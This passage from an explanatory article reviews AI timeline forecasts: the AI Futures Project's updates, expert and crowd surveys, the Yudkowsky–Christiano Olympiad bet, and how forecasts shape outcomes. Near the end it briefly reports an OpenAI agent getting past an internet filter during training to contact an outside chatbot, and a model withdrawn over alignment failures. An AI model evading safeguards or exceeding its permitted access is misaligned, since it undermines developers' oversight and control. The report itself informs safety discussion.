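| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the fast trend, and both men now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3), or roughly a third of his total change.

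Uncertainty about that line led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to add two more methods in August. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other extrapolates uplift, u, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Since u is 1 when AI gives no help, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. The time to an automated coder is then

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)],

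where d is the doubling time and U is the uplift an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. The milestone is then 21 months away, in about May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the wait is 33 months. The estimate of today's uplift comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which METR considers weak evidence.

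All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams, because the same people chose the parameters and ran most of them through the same model. The AI Futures Project admits that it might have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views when choosing the parameters, though it tried not to look at the results while doing so.

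Less than three months later the forecasts moved again, because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

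The speed-up from AI had been one of the scenario's worst-scoring predictions, which the project attributed partly to having overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. In November the speed-up seemed to be ahead of schedule. It is probably the most important number in the forecast and among the hardest to measure, so its score could change again.

Other observers drew different conclusions that month. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below one half. He thought many forecasters were adjusting to evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Naam thought *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart were much too optimistic about real research work. He relied on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and used little from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail. Those who expected faster progress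 relied mainly on evidence from one company, while Naam relied on evidence from two others, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

### What surveys and crowds expect

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various jobs. The median answers were 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery, and the researchers expected their own job to be automated later than these. Ten years later, AI leads about a quarter of the research at Anthropic, while people still work in retail sales. AI research is not yet fully automated, so the forecast has not failed, but the predicted order looks doubtful.

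The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, changed in later surveys in the series. It was 2060 in 2022, and Sarma and colleagues report that it fell to 2047 in 2023. A 13-year change in one year suggests that the respondents did not have firm reasons for the earlier date.

Wording affects the answers even more. The same survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time economic deployment takes, but the questionnaire told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents seem to imagine something different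 when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

The way a question is framed can shift the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. The surveys asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a set number of years. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such changes at 10 to 15 years. A survey like this cannot give much support to a phase model that claims to date a transition to within five years.

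In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80 per cent likely. Someone who accepted both the experts' date and that estimate would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The definition was also demanding, since AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute has separately suggested that its median expert is underestimating progress.

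Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has a question with a much weaker standard. Its "weakly general AI" must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of interpreting pronouns, and learn an old Atari game from limited play. In 2023 the crowd's median forecast was around 2026, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. AI improved enormously over those three years, so the delay probably reflects this odd combination of tests more than general ability. No company has much reason to build one system that meets all four conditions. Sarma and colleagues note that over a longer period, the crowd's forecasts for such thresholds have instead fallen from about 50 years away to about five.

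Nobody can check these AGI forecasts yet, but short-term forecasts by the same kinds of people are a partial substitute. Respondents to a survey about 2025 overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, expecting 88 per cent when the best model reached 81. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the AGI companies by about half, according to AI Futures Project.

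Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. If scores fall short of their forecasts, these people have some reason to move their dates later. Others expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so a high score gives them little reason to change their dates. Sarma and colleagues note that skill with short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They also note that nobody knows whether to give more weight to AI researchers or to skilled forecasters.

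### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried to find a short-term question to which their views of AI progress would predict different answers. Christiano expected gradual improvement, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden gains. In exchanges in 2021 and 2022, they estimated the probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. Christiano gave 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent.

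In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now put the probability that Yudkowsky is right at about 67 per cent (16/24). If no AI had won gold, that probability would have fallen only to about 48 per cent (84/176).

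A twofold difference between the two forecasts is modest evidence, and it concerns timing more than suddenness. Both men had thought gold unlikely. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points the year before, one short of that year's gold threshold, so anyone following the contest had a year's warning. Christiano could lose the bet even if progress was gradual, as long as it was faster than he expected. He had given only a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025, and neither model solved the sixth problem that year.

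Testing gradual against sudden change requires an event that could happen under one view but not the other. According to Sarma and colleagues, Christiano defines slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one. That is easy to check afterwards, but only once growth is already extraordinary. His argument also implies that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. METR's estimate for Anthropic fits this so far, but a sudden takeoff would also have to pass through a twofold speed-up, and might just do so faster.

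Gradual progress can still be fast. According to Zvi, by November 2026 Christiano himself thought very rapid progress was close and an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. The two camps now disagree more about how much warning would precede large changes than about whether those changes could come soon.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and give Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore noticed a regular improvement in chips, the industry then planned around it, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies expected to lose customers if they fell behind, so they spent what it took to keep up. Likewise, a company that announces a date for its own research milestone, as OpenAI did with its research intern, can move staff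 and computers to meet it.

Accurate forecasts can be hard to interpret because forecasts can influence investment. If investors believe that AGI will arrive by 2030 and pay for enough computers to make it happen, the forecast will come true, but the date may depend more on their investment than on any natural sequence of phases. If investors had expected AGI in 2060, the same phases might have come in the same order decades later.

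A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Christiano's prediction came with a call to pause until developers had much better safety and security. If governments or companies followed that call, 2027 might pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and his forecast would look just like one that had overestimated the technology.

Companies did pause some of their work in 2026, though mostly in response to accidents. After OpenAI's two-week pause in August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. OpenAI also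 withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended.

A forecaster who had correctly predicted what GPT-6.1 Astra could do would still have been wrong about its release. But the delay was short. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest leading model, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. So far the pauses have probably moved release dates by weeks or months, much less than the 13-year difference between the forecasts from two consecutive surveys of researchers.

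Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. This keeps guesses about politics out of its forecasts, but it also makes them harder to prove wrong. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the project could point to any pause that year, and critics could reply that the pause was too short to matter. To avoid this, forecasters would have to state beforehand how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast, for instance as a share of the computing power used for training. By that measure, OpenAI's August restrictions on its Astra model would hardly have counted as a slowdown.
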